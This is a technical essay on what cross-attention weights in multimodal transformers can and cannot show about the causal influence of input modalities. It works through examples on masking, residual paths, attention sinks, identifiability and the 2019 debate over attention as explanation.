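# What Cross-Attention Weights Can and Cannot Show About Causal Influence Between Input Modalities

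## Cross-attention and the claims made from it

Cross-attention is a neural network mechanism that lets the part of a model producing an output use information from an encoded input, often one of a different kind. A speech recogniser uses it to access the recording as it produces each word, an image captioner to access the picture, and a forecasting model to access news reports alongside numerical data. At each step, the mechanism assigns weights between 0 and 1, which add up to 1, to the parts of the encoded input. Researchers often plot these weights as a heatmap and interpret it as showing which input, or which kind of input, led the model to its answer. How far the weights support that interpretation depends on how the model computes them and on the specific conclusion drawn.

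Most models with cross-attention are based on the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer divides its input into small units called *tokens*, such as pieces of words, patches of an image, or short stretches of a numeric series. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The *encoder* turns the input vectors into a new sequence of vectors, one per position, and the *decoder* uses that sequence to produce the output, usually one token at a time. Both consist of *layers*, each of which transforms the vectors and passes them to the next. Within a layer, several attention *heads* perform the same kind of calculation in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A *modality* is a kind of input, such as text, audio, images, or numeric series.

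### From query to weight

The formula for one head is short:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds the *queries*, which come from the decoder. K and V hold the *keys* and *values*, which come from the encoder. The model computes each by multiplying its current vectors by a learned matrix, so each decoder position has one query and each encoded position has one key and one value. The number d is the length of a query or key.

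Suppose a captioner has written "a brown" and must produce the next word, and the encoder has reduced the picture to three positions (a real one would have hundreds). The model multiplies the query at the current decoder position, entry by entry, with each of the three keys and adds up the products. If the three sums are 4, 2 and 0, and d is 4, dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. This division keeps scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. The softmax then raises the constant e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The results, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, are the cross-attention weights. The model multiplies each of the three values by its weight and adds them up, and the resulting vector is the head's contribution to the next word. Stacking the rows of weights for all decoder positions gives an *attention map*.

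A real decoder has many such maps because each head produces its own. In *FiCoTS* (2025), a forecaster in which the numeric series supplies the queries and text supplies the keys and values, each head applies its own three matrices, and the model then joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. A decoder with six layers of eight heads produces 48 maps for a single output, and they need not agree. A single published map therefore shows either one head or an average over several. The meaning of a weight also depends on what each encoded position represents. *FiCoTS* reduces each text to one vector before this step, so its weights apply to whole texts, not to individual words.

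The designer fixes some cross-attention weights before training. *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026), a model for kidney transplant patients, lets each point in a series of clinical measurements query the doctors' notes, but masks every note written after that point. *Focused Decoding Enables 3D Anatomical Detection by Transformers* (Wittmann, Navarro and colleagues, 2022) locates organs in CT scans. Its mask adds minus infinity to the score of every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) outside the region where an atlas places the organ, so the softmax gives those voxels a weight of exactly zero.

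### Cross-attention and self-attention

Self-attention uses the same formula as cross-attention, but the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, so each position draws on the others. Many models alternate the two. The forecaster in *MoHETS* (2026) first runs self-attention over the series it has to predict, then takes queries from the result and keys and values from a second sequence of covariates, such as calendar indicators or weather readings.

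Cross-attention can also run both ways. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi, 2026) forecasts twelve weeks of influenza-like illness from the previous 36 weeks of surveillance figures and accompanying text. In one lane the 36 numeric positions query the 36 text positions, and in the other the text queries the numbers. The notation can mislead readers interested in influence because its arrows point from the querying side to the side that supplies the content. The lane with numeric queries is written n→t, although its content moves from text to numbers.

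Many current image–text models have no cross-attention layers. An image encoder converts the picture into tokens, which the model places in one sequence with the words of the prompt and processes with self-attention. Attention weight is then divided between image tokens and words, including words the model has already produced, so the picture's share can vary. In a cross-attention layer over an encoded picture, that share is always 1 because the decoder can attend only to image vectors there. The image vectors also change from layer to layer in the single-sequence design, whereas the output of a separate encoder stays fixed across the decoder's layers. Results therefore carry over only in part from one design to the other.

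Both designs are common in explainability research. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a systematic review of explainability in multimodal attention-based models, counts 13 papers whose models concatenate the inputs at the start, 13 with cross-attention in one direction and six with cross-attention in both. Some papers appear in more than one group.

### Four claims from one map

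Suppose the influenza forecaster assigns a weight of 0.4 to the text from one week in November. A reader could draw at least four conclusions from that number, each of which would be true under different conditions.

*Alignment* is the claim that an output corresponds to a particular input, such as a French word to the English word it translates, or a word in a caption to a region of the picture. This is the oldest interpretation of attention weights, since attention began in machine translation, and people can check it against correct pairs marked by hand.

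*Relevance* is the claim that the input matters to the prediction. It is the usual wording in model descriptions and the vaguest. *Temporal Fusion Nexus* describes its cross-attention as retrieving the "most relevant" information from the notes for each clinical time point. Wittmann and colleagues state that the weights indicate the importance of voxels for prediction, and conclude that their detector relies mainly on the organ and its immediate surroundings. Neither description settles whether the input is useful for the task or whether the model uses it.

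An *effect within the model* is more definite. It is how much the output changes when someone removes or replaces an input, or blocks an internal path, and anyone with access to the model can measure it by running the model twice. Hashemi and colleagues claim such an effect. Masking the history to which their model gives high weight worsens the forecast more than random masking does. They add that a recency confound limits any causal interpretation, presumably because recent weeks both receive high weight and matter to almost any forecast.

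*Causal influence in the world* is the amount by which one real quantity would change if someone altered another, regardless of what any model does. If the November text reports crowded clinics, the forecaster may give it a large weight, and deleting it may lower the forecast. But the report doesn't cause infections, so withdrawing it from publication would leave the epidemic more or less unchanged. An input can therefore have a large effect within the model and a causal influence close to zero in the world.

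Readers easily confuse this last claim with Granger causality, a forecasting concept that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. A series X *Granger-causes* a series Y if the best forecast of Y from the past of both has a smaller error variance than the best forecast from the past of Y alone. News reports could Granger-cause influenza figures because reporters hear about full waiting rooms before the surveillance data appear. The definition involves no intervention on X, and a hidden common cause can satisfy it. It also does not refer to attention, and X may carry useful information that a particular model never learns to use.

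An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what drives the model's output, and *plausible* if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Wittmann and colleagues judge their own cross-attention maps the most explainable of those they compare, because the weights gather around the organ, while the maps of a standard detection transformer scatter across the scan. A radiologist would surely find the concentrated maps more plausible. But the mask had already set every weight outside the organ's region to zero, so part of the concentration comes from the atlas and would appear even in a model that had learned little. It is just as possible for a scattered map to be faithful to a model that relies on odd parts of the scan, and Wittmann and colleagues themselves suggest that the scatter may indicate memorised quirks of the dataset.

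### How common the readings are

Kibria and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work published between January 2020 and January 2024 and kept 55 publications. Attention-based methods were the most common type of explanation, used in 34.6% of the papers that explain a model, or 18 of 52. Because the search selected papers that already discuss explainability, the percentage shows how often researchers choose these methods when they explain a multimodal model, but it does not extend to multimodal research in general.

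The review's case descriptions may be more informative than the percentage. One group working on autonomous driving averaged the maps of all heads in the final cross-attention layer and presented the result as an explanation of how the modalities interact. Another group, which assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, displayed "top attention scores" without specifying how it calculated them and did not evaluate the explanations. Several other papers omit how they combined their heads.

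Evaluation is limited throughout. Kibria and colleagues find 81 instances, of which 47 are qualitative, meaning that someone judges the explanations against intuition, domain knowledge or another model. Three are quantitative studies with human participants. They class 18 as tests of faithfulness, but this group includes scores such as BLEU, which measures the overlap between a generated text and a human reference and is therefore evidence of plausibility instead. Only two of the studies they describe mask inputs in order of supposed importance and track how fast accuracy falls. The reviewers call the validity of attention as an explanation contested, referring to a dispute that began in 2019, but they still read attention causally when they write that attention scores can depict how much influence tokens have on each other with respect to the final prediction.

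The practice has continued since early 2024, when the review's sample ends. *UniCast* (Park, Han and Hovy, 2025) adds a picture and a text to a pretrained forecasting model. The picture is a plot of the input series, and the text is a description of the same series by a language model instructed to report trend and seasonality. A cross-attention step, which the paper calls modality routing, uses stretches of the series as queries and the encoded picture and text as keys and values. The paper interprets the weights as "modality credit assignment rather than alignment scores" and describes the step as amplifying informative modalities and suppressing noise. This explicitly claims that the weights show relevance, and comes close to claiming that they show effect. The formula supports a weaker claim, because the picture and the text share a single softmax. The weights can shift credit from one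 to the other, but they always total 1, even if both inputs are useless.

According to their captions, the paper's heatmaps show attention separately within the image encoder, the text model and the forecasting model, not these routing weights. The image maps spread widely in early layers and narrow to parts of the plotted curve in later ones, and Park and colleagues infer that UniCast filters out irrelevant detail and emphasises what helps the forecast. In the text maps, phrases such as "upward trend" receive high weights while the forecast also goes up, and they infer that text supplies high-level guidance about the trend. Neither inference follows. The image encoder is pretrained and frozen, and the paper shows no maps of it without UniCast's trained prompts, so the narrowing may be something the encoder does anyway. A rising series produces both the phrase "upward trend" and, in any competent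 forecaster, a rising forecast, so the two would match even if the text had no effect.

Liang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *TAC-Time*, go further and infer the direction of influence. Their forecaster converts text into extra numeric channels, places them beside the original channels and runs self-attention across all of them. The paper uses the term cross-modal attention, although the model has no cross-attention layer. They average the attention maps over heads in the last encoder layer of the branch that handles seasonal patterns. The weights are larger where numeric channels query text channels than where text channels query numeric ones. From this they infer that the model works mainly by feeding textual knowledge into the numeric channels, with little information passing the other way. In the Agriculture and Economy datasets, the numeric channels give more weight to text than to one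 another, while in Climate and Traffic they mostly attend to one another. They argue that this pattern explains why text helps more in some datasets than in others.

For Agriculture, the weights behind the heatmaps are weak evidence that the model singles out any channel. The highest weight from a numeric channel to a text channel is 0.16, the same as the highest between numeric channels. The dataset has three numeric channels and the model adds three text channels, so an even spread over the six would give each about 0.17. Six weights of at most 0.16 sum to less than 1, so the softmax presumably covers a few other tokens as well, which would make the even share somewhat lower.

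The paper's error tables also fit the reading badly. iTransformer is the numbers-only architecture on which TAC-Time builds, so comparing the two comes close to Granger's question of whether the text adds anything to the past of the numbers. By that comparison the mean squared error falls by about 5% in Agriculture, 6% in Economy, 6% in Climate and 2% in Traffic, which puts Climate with the supposed heavy users of text. Liang and colleagues also report what happens when they reassign the texts at random to other dates:

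| Dataset | Reading of the attention map | Error with texts in place | Error with texts shuffled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | strong use of text | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.3% |
| Economy | strong use of text | 0.202 | 0.204 | 1.0% |
| Climate | weak use of text | 0.324 | 0.340 | 4.9% |
| Traffic | weak use of text | 0.203 | 0.232 | 14.3% |

Ranking the datasets by how much shuffling the text increases the model's error gives the opposite order to the one the attention maps suggest. Where the maps show numeric channels attending heavily to text, giving the model the wrong text makes almost no difference to its error. The largest increase is in Traffic, where the maps show little attention to text. Shuffling is an imperfect test, since a text from the wrong month still gives the model some information about the general subject, and four datasets are few.

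## What the algebra of a weight leaves out

An attention map shows the weights but not the values they multiply, and the layer then adds the result to vectors that bypassed attention. So both measurements could be correct even though shuffling the texts produced the opposite ranking of TAC-Time's datasets from its heatmaps.

### The effect of removing a position

Write aᵢ for the weight of encoded position i and vᵢ for its value, so that the head's output is o = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Suppose someone hides position j from the decoder by setting its score to minus infinity, as the atlas mask does in the organ detector. The softmax now divides the other exponentials by a smaller total, so every remaining weight grows by the factor 1/(1 − aⱼ) and they again sum to 1. The new output is

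o′ = (o − aⱼvⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

and subtracting it from the old one gives

o − o′ = aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ) · (vⱼ − o)

The first factor depends only on the weight and grows with it. The second is the distance between the position's value and the head's original output. If that distance is zero, removing the position does not change that output, even if its weight is close to 1.

Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and, for simplicity, single-number values of 3, 1 and 11. The output is 1.5 + 0.4 + 1.1 = 3. Removing the first position rescales the other two weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. Removing the second instead raises the output by 1.33 to 4.33, and removing only the third lowers it by 0.89 to 2.11. The most attended position therefore has no effect, while the least attended has a considerable one. In a real model, values are vectors and would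 rarely match the output exactly, but the formula is the same. Later layers may also respond strongly to a change in one direction and hardly at all to an equally large change in another.

An alternative to masking is *value zeroing*, proposed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). It replaces one position's value with zeros, leaves all the weights unchanged and compares the layer's output before and after. The argument for it is that deleting an input also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern that the researcher wanted to study. In the example, zeroing each of the three values in turn changes the head's output by 1.5, 0.4 and 1.1. A third method replaces the value with an average one, here 5.

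| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Change if masked, other weights rescaled | 0 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Change if value set to 0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Change if value set to the average, 5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The weights and the three interventions give four different rankings. All three changes have the form aⱼ(vⱼ − r), where r is what replaces the missing value: zero, the average or, with masking, the output o′ that the other positions produce together. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score inputs by their contribution to a prediction, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method depends on a choice of this kind. They also point out that two ways of filling a gap, with typical values or with values that fit the remaining inputs, agree only if the inputs are independent,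 which a picture and its caption are not. The size of an effect within the model is therefore defined only for a specified intervention.

### Why weights cannot give a modality's share

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so they don't show how much an encoded picture contributes. That depends on what happens to the head's output afterwards. The *residual path* carries the decoder's own vector around the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Some models first multiply that output by a learned *gate*.

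*Flamingo* (2022), an influential image–text model, and MOSS-VL, a video model from the OpenMOSS Team (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026), both use such gates. In MOSS-VL, 12 of the decoder's 48 layers are gated cross-attention layers. The gate is the hyperbolic tangent of a learned number that starts at zero, so training begins from an intact language model. At that point the model already computes a full set of attention maps, but the picture has no effect on the output.

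A gate near zero has almost the same result. Suppose the decoder's vector is the single number 10, the picture consists of the three positions from the earlier example, and the gate is 0.02. The layer produces 10 + 0.02 × 3 = 10.06, so blocking the entire picture would change the output by 0.06. With a gate of 0.5, the layer produces 11.5, of which the picture supplies 1.5. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both cases.

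Reporting the gate instead of the weights would not quite solve the problem. *Flamingo* plots the gates of its three-billion-parameter model during training and finds that they grow quickly from zero and tend to be larger in deeper layers. But the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions, because the vectors entering the gate may also vary in scale with depth. A gate of 0.02 on an attention output of 300 contributes 6, four times as much as the gate of 0.5 did on an output of 3. In MOSS-VL, some information about the video also reaches the answer without passing through cross-attention, because the model inserts a timestamp and a placeholder for each frame into the text.

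Most transformers have no gate, but they do have the residual path. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much it matters in BERT, a widely used text encoder. They split each attention block's output vector into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself, then divided the length of the first part by the sum of both lengths. Using attention weights alone, the other tokens' share is 97.1% on average. Including the lengths of the value vectors lowers it to 85.2%, adding the residual path lowers it to 22.3%, and adding the normalisation step that follows lowers it to 18.8%. In RoBERTa, a related encoder, the share falls from 95.8% to 16.2% over the same steps.

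These percentages come from self-attention in text encoders and leave out the feed-forward network that completes each layer, so they are not estimates for cross-attention. The same arithmetic does apply to a cross-attention layer, where the residual path carries the decoder's vector and the attention output carries the encoded picture. Comparing the lengths of these two vectors would give a rough idea of the picture's share in that layer, which the sum of the weights cannot give.

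### Mixed positions, missing signs and averaged heads

Before the decoder receives an image patch's vector, the encoder has blended in information from other patches, a process known as *context mixing*. Anyone who draws the attention weights as a heatmap over the picture is assuming that the encoded vector at position 7 still stands for patch 7. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, passed 408 pieces of text through BERT and used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

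This seems to clash with the finding that BERT's attention blocks mostly preserve their input. Part of the difference probably comes from how the contributions are added. Brunner and colleagues sum the lengths of the other tokens' individual contributions, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues sum the vectors first, so contributions in opposite directions can cancel. The gradient measure also accumulates over all the layers so far. An observer can still usually tell which token an encoded vector came from, although most of its content may have come from other tokens. The position's own token was the largest single contributor for about 70% of positions in the last two layers, and a linear map followed by a search for the nearest input token recovered the right one 93% of the time in the last layer.

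Mixing makes claims about modalities least reliable when the encoder combines the modalities before the decoder attends. Suppose the text positions in a forecasting model have already attended to the numeric series, and half of what each position holds comes from the numbers. A later weight of 0.8 on the text positions would then correspond to about 0.4 for the text itself, and even this estimate assumes that contributions simply multiply from layer to layer.

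Weights also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. In the three-position example, the second position lowers the output from 4.33 to 3 and the third raises it from 2.11 to 3, but their weights, 0.4 and 0.1, are both positive. A report of school closures could receive a large weight in an influenza forecaster because it lowers the forecast, and a reader could mistake that weight for support for a high forecast.

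Averaging over heads discards still more information. If one head gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the averaged map shows 0.5 for each. But if the value vectors have length 0.1 in the first head and 5 in the second, and all point the same way, the first position contributes 0.59 to the sum over heads and the second contributes 4.51. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) weighted each head by its estimated influence on the output of a German–English translation model. This lowered the error against hand-marked word alignments by 2.7 percentage points when they matched source words to the decoder's input word, but by only 0.1 points when they matched them to its output word. They attribute the difference to heads being less specialised in the last layers.

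### Attention sinks

The weights must sum to one even when no encoded position is useful, and trained models often concentrate them on a position with little content, called an *attention sink*. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds sinks across architectures and modalities, including on the first token of a text in language models and on background patches in image models. A bright spot in an attention map over an empty part of a photograph may be a sink.

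In cross-attention for translation, the sink can take most of the weight. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, ran Meta's NLLB-200 translation model on 1,000 English sentences with Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo as target languages. Summed over all layers, heads and decoding steps, 78% to 87% of the weight fell on special tokens, chiefly the marker that ends the source sentence. Ordinary tokens (words and word pieces) received 9% to 17%, compared with 17% to 20% when the targets were German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi. Elsewhere the paper gives the share of ordinary tokens as 30% to 35%, which contradicts its table, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

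Ferrando and Costa-jussà had already examined the value vectors behind such weights. In the translation models they trained from five random starting points, one token at the end of the source sentence had a value vector of almost zero length. This token was usually the end marker, but in one model it was the final full stop. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why attending to such a token has almost no effect. The length of a weighted average cannot exceed the weighted average of the lengths, so when nearly all the weight lies on a near-zero value vector, the attention output is also near zero. The residual path then carries the decoder's vector forward almost unchanged.

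Whether the sink has an effect also depends on the intervention. Suppose its weight is 0.83 and its value is exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the head's output but leaves only 0.17 of the weight for the other positions. Zeroing the value changes nothing, but masking the position divides the remaining weights by 0.17, which makes the output almost six times as large.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà think the model uses this to balance the source sentence against the translation so far. After "ladies and", an English decoder hardly needs the German to predict "gentlemen", and the weight goes to the sink. For 49.1% of adpositions (words such as "of" and "by") in their test set, more than half the weight went to the end marker or final full stop, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. They also estimated the source's contribution separately, by adding small random noise to the source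 embeddings, and in the sentence they examine closely this estimate agreed with the length of the attention output. They conclude that cross-attention is well suited to interpreting translation models.

The argument about shares has an exception when the sink's value is known to be close to zero. The weight outside the sink then roughly indicates how much a decoding step draws on the source. A common remedy for sinks removes this information. Mutisya and Mugane delete the special tokens and punctuation and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, which makes the pattern among the words easier to see. But after rescaling, a step that had 95% of its weight on the sink can look identical to one that had 5%.

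Some sinks do contribute to the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examines models that combine several modalities and finds sink values that are short but structured. Most tokens attend strongly to the sink, so its value enters most outputs, and shifting the heads' outputs towards that value improved performance. A researcher therefore has to inspect the values in each model before concluding that a position has no effect.

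An obvious correction is to multiply each weight by the length of its transformed value. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) applies this to BERT and to a translation model, where it also yields better word alignments. In BERT, the weight on the token that separates two passages has a rank correlation of −0.69 with the length of its transformed value, so the weight tends to be largest when the transformed value is shortest. For ordinary tokens the correlation is −0.06. Length alone does not reproduce the removal formula, though, because masking a long value that lies close to the output still has little effect.

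*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests BERT on sentences in which one word settles the grammar. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines whether the model should choose "do" or "does". BERT makes this kind of choice correctly 96% of the time, so it presumably uses the decisive word. Yet raw attention weights identified that word less well than random scores did.

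### Different weights, same output

Suppose an observer knows the three values in the example (3, 1 and 11) and the output, 3, and tries to work out the weights. The true weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) fit, but so do (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.2). A softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can get arbitrarily close. The first position's weight is 0.5 in the first solution, 1 in the second and 0 in the third.

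Brunner and colleagues prove the general case. They call attention weights *identifiable* if a head's output determines them uniquely. If each value vector has d entries, the output gives d equations for the weights, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 gives one more. With more than d + 1 positions, the weights can therefore always change without changing the output or their sum. Small enough changes keep every weight positive, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. The proof is for self-attention, but it uses only the weights and the values, so it also applies to cross-attention. In MOSS-VL, each head's value vectors have 128 entries, and a video can easily supply more than 129 positions. A forecaster that attends to 36 weeks of text could stay below the limit.

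Their remedy, *effective attention*, subtracts the part of the weights that makes no difference to the output. It is identical to ordinary attention for inputs of up to 64 tokens, the size of BERT's heads, and differs more as the text gets longer beyond that. It removes the peak on the separator token in BERT's middle layers. Effective attention need not sum to 1 and can be negative, which Brunner and colleagues suggest may carry useful information. For the three positions, it is 0.07, 0.02 and 0.25, so the position with the smallest ordinary weight has the largest effective attention.

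*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis ignores how a model generates its weights. An alternative set of weights matters only if some queries and keys could produce it, and the paper finds that identifiability depends heavily on the dimension of the key vectors. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts that the problem exists for long inputs and constructs "efficient" weights that are unique and still form a probability distribution.

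The objection is fair, and it probably narrows the set of alternative weights in a real model. The model also did compute one particular set of weights, even if others would have served. But "the model gave this word half its attention, and hence this answer" is a much weaker explanation if a weight near zero would have led to the same answer. Even unique weights would not show the effect of removing a position, because that effect would still depend on the position's value.

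### A causal reading of self-attention

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, defend a causal reading that is subtler than treating each weight as an effect. They start from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that each determine one variable from its direct causes and a noise term. If the equations are linear and the noise is normally distributed, solving them expresses every variable as a weighted sum of the noise terms. Each coefficient is the total effect of one variable on another, added up over all the causal paths between them. Self-attention also produces weighted sums, so Rohekar and colleagues match the attention matrix A to the total effects and the values to the noise. If values at different positions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is AAᵀ, which can be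 computed from the attention map alone.

A standard causal-discovery algorithm then tests whether two positions remain correlated when others are held fixed, and removes the link between them if they don't. This can distinguish a word linked directly to the prediction from one that correlates with it only through a third word, which raw weights can't do. The algorithm allows for hidden common causes and produces a set of causal graphs that fit the correlations equally well.

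Their explanation method, CLEANN, adds the model's prediction to the input and builds such a graph from the last layer's attention matrix. It then deletes candidate sets of the inputs that the graph connects to the prediction, in order of increasing size, and reruns the model until the prediction changes.

On film reviews that a version of BERT had classified as positive or negative, CLEANN deleted fewer tokens than a search guided by raw attention. It deleted an average of 2.82 tokens against 5.52 for 20-token reviews, and 3.53 against 13.14 for 60-token reviews. A stronger baseline, which adds a token to the set only if removing it narrows the gap to the second-ranked prediction, deleted an average of 3.62 and 6.41. In one negative review, CLEANN selected "bad" and "but", while the two baselines paired "bad" with "pizza" or "cinema". CLEANN's advantage was smaller with a film recommender,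 where its set was smaller than the raw-attention search's in about a quarter of viewing histories and larger in a tenth.

The theory assumes that the relations are linear with normally distributed noise, and that the covariance of the values is close to the identity matrix. It also assumes the *causal Markov* condition, which requires that a variable be independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are fixed. Another assumption is *faithfulness*, which requires that every independence in the data follow from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. This use of the term in causal discovery is unrelated to faithful explanations. Each output vector in the last layer must also correspond to exactly one input symbol.

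The weakest assumption is that the values at different positions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem, but that theorem describes the shape of a distribution and does not make values uncorrelated. Context mixing gives the values shared content, and sinks make their variances unequal. Suppose two positions each give 0.83 of their weight to a sink with a value of zero, and the remaining 0.17 to two unrelated tokens. Their outputs have nothing in common, yet AAᵀ yields a correlation of 0.96. Holding the sink fixed in the later tests may remove some of this false correlation, but AAᵀ uses only the weights and so does not account for the sink's value being zero.

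A related difficulty is that attention weights may not be identifiable from the outputs. Two attention matrices with identical outputs can have different AAᵀ and so lead to different graphs. The published reviews probably avoid this problem because they have at most 60 tokens, fewer than the 64 dimensions of a standard BERT head. The requirement of one output vector per symbol holds up fairly well, since the input token can often still be identified from its last-layer vector. But the formula for the outputs includes only weights and values, so it omits the residual path.

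CLEANN's individual explanations do not depend on these assumptions, because the method confirms each one by deleting tokens and running the model again. This gives direct evidence of an effect within the model. The method uses the attention matrix to choose which tokens to delete, and the smaller sets show that the graph guides this search better than raw weights do, but not that the graph is correct. According to the theorem, the method also recovers the causal structure that generated the sequence, such as a viewer's reasons for choosing one film after another. The experiments cannot test this claim, because neither the reviews nor the viewing histories come with a known causal graph.

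The method does not transfer directly to cross-attention, where the rows of A are decoder positions and the columns are encoder positions. AAᵀ then contains correlations among decoder positions only, so the graph omits the image or text that the decoder attends to. In a model that places words and image tokens in one sequence, the rows of A would include both modalities, but the assumption about the values would be no safer.

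## Experiments that alter the attention weights

The algebra shows that a model could give the same output with different attention weights, but it doesn't show how much a trained model's answers depend on the weights it computes. In 2019 several groups tested this by changing the weights and recording what happened to the predictions. The dispute that followed is now partly of historical interest, because most of it concerned text classifiers with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer. A recurrent encoder reads a text word by word and updates a summary of what it has read so far. The usual choice was the BiLSTM, which reads in both directions, so the vector at each position can contain information from the whole text.

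### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on seven two-class datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and on several question-answering and sentence-pair tasks. They proposed that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and substantially different weights should lead to a different prediction.

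For the first condition, they used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting the word changes the output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets and classes, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The BiLSTM's context mixing therefore probably causes much of the disagreement, since attention ranks positions while gradients and deletions rank words.

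Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the many unimportant words in a text add noise to τ. The same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but on every dataset except one, these two measures agreed better with each other than with attention.

To test the second condition, that different weights should produce different predictions, Jain and Wallace (2019) shuffled each example's weights 100 times. In one negative film review, where the heatmap made "waste" look decisive, the median change in the output was only 0.006. They also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but keep a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They measured the difference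 between sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many examples, the adversarial weights came close to that maximum.

The diabetes data were an exception. When the model had predicted from a discharge summary that a patient was diabetic, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the summary are enough to identify the diagnosis.

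### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's output, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They masked positions at the attention layer in models that classified Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

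Removing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but the two effects were often almost the same, even when the weights differed by 0.4. One of the models tested attends first to words and then to whole sentences. Removing its most attended sentence changed the predicted topic for 9.2% of the Yahoo questions, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence. These texts average about six sentences, so one might have expected the top sentence to matter more often.

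They then removed positions in descending order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and compared this order with others. The better the order, the fewer removals this should take. The attention order took fewer removals than a random one. But they also ranked positions by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every model with an encoder, the number of texts where this gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order was at least 1.6 times the number where it took more.

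Highly attended positions may have influenced the prediction even if the class changed only after many of them were removed. If four sentences in a question all mention football, removing three of them may leave the predicted topic unchanged. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the general problem: when two components do the same job, removing either one alone makes it look unimportant, but removing both has a large effect. Redundancy can't fully explain the result, however, because removing positions in gradient order often changed the class after fewer removals from the same text.

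The encoder also made a large difference. In recurrent models that attend directly to words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the positions, which usually numbered in the hundreds, before the class changed. With a convolutional encoder, where each position draws on at most two neighbours on either side, the class changed much sooner. Without any encoder it changed sooner still, and attention then ranked positions about as well as gradients or better.

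### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but did not accept the argument from alternative weights. They objected that no trained model had produced those weights, since Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each example after detaching the attention layer from the parameters that normally compute its weights. They also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the weights have to match only one probability, so it is unsurprising that alternatives exist.

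Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether these tasks need attention by training versions of the classifiers with all attention weights fixed to be equal. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 for one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 for another. It fell more for IMDB (0.902 to 0.879) and for diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). The two researchers excluded both news datasets, reasoning that a task that doesn't need attention can't test whether attention explains anything. This is a reasonable criticism of the experiment. It also implies that a heatmap from such a classifier explains little, and a reader can't tell this from the heatmap alone.

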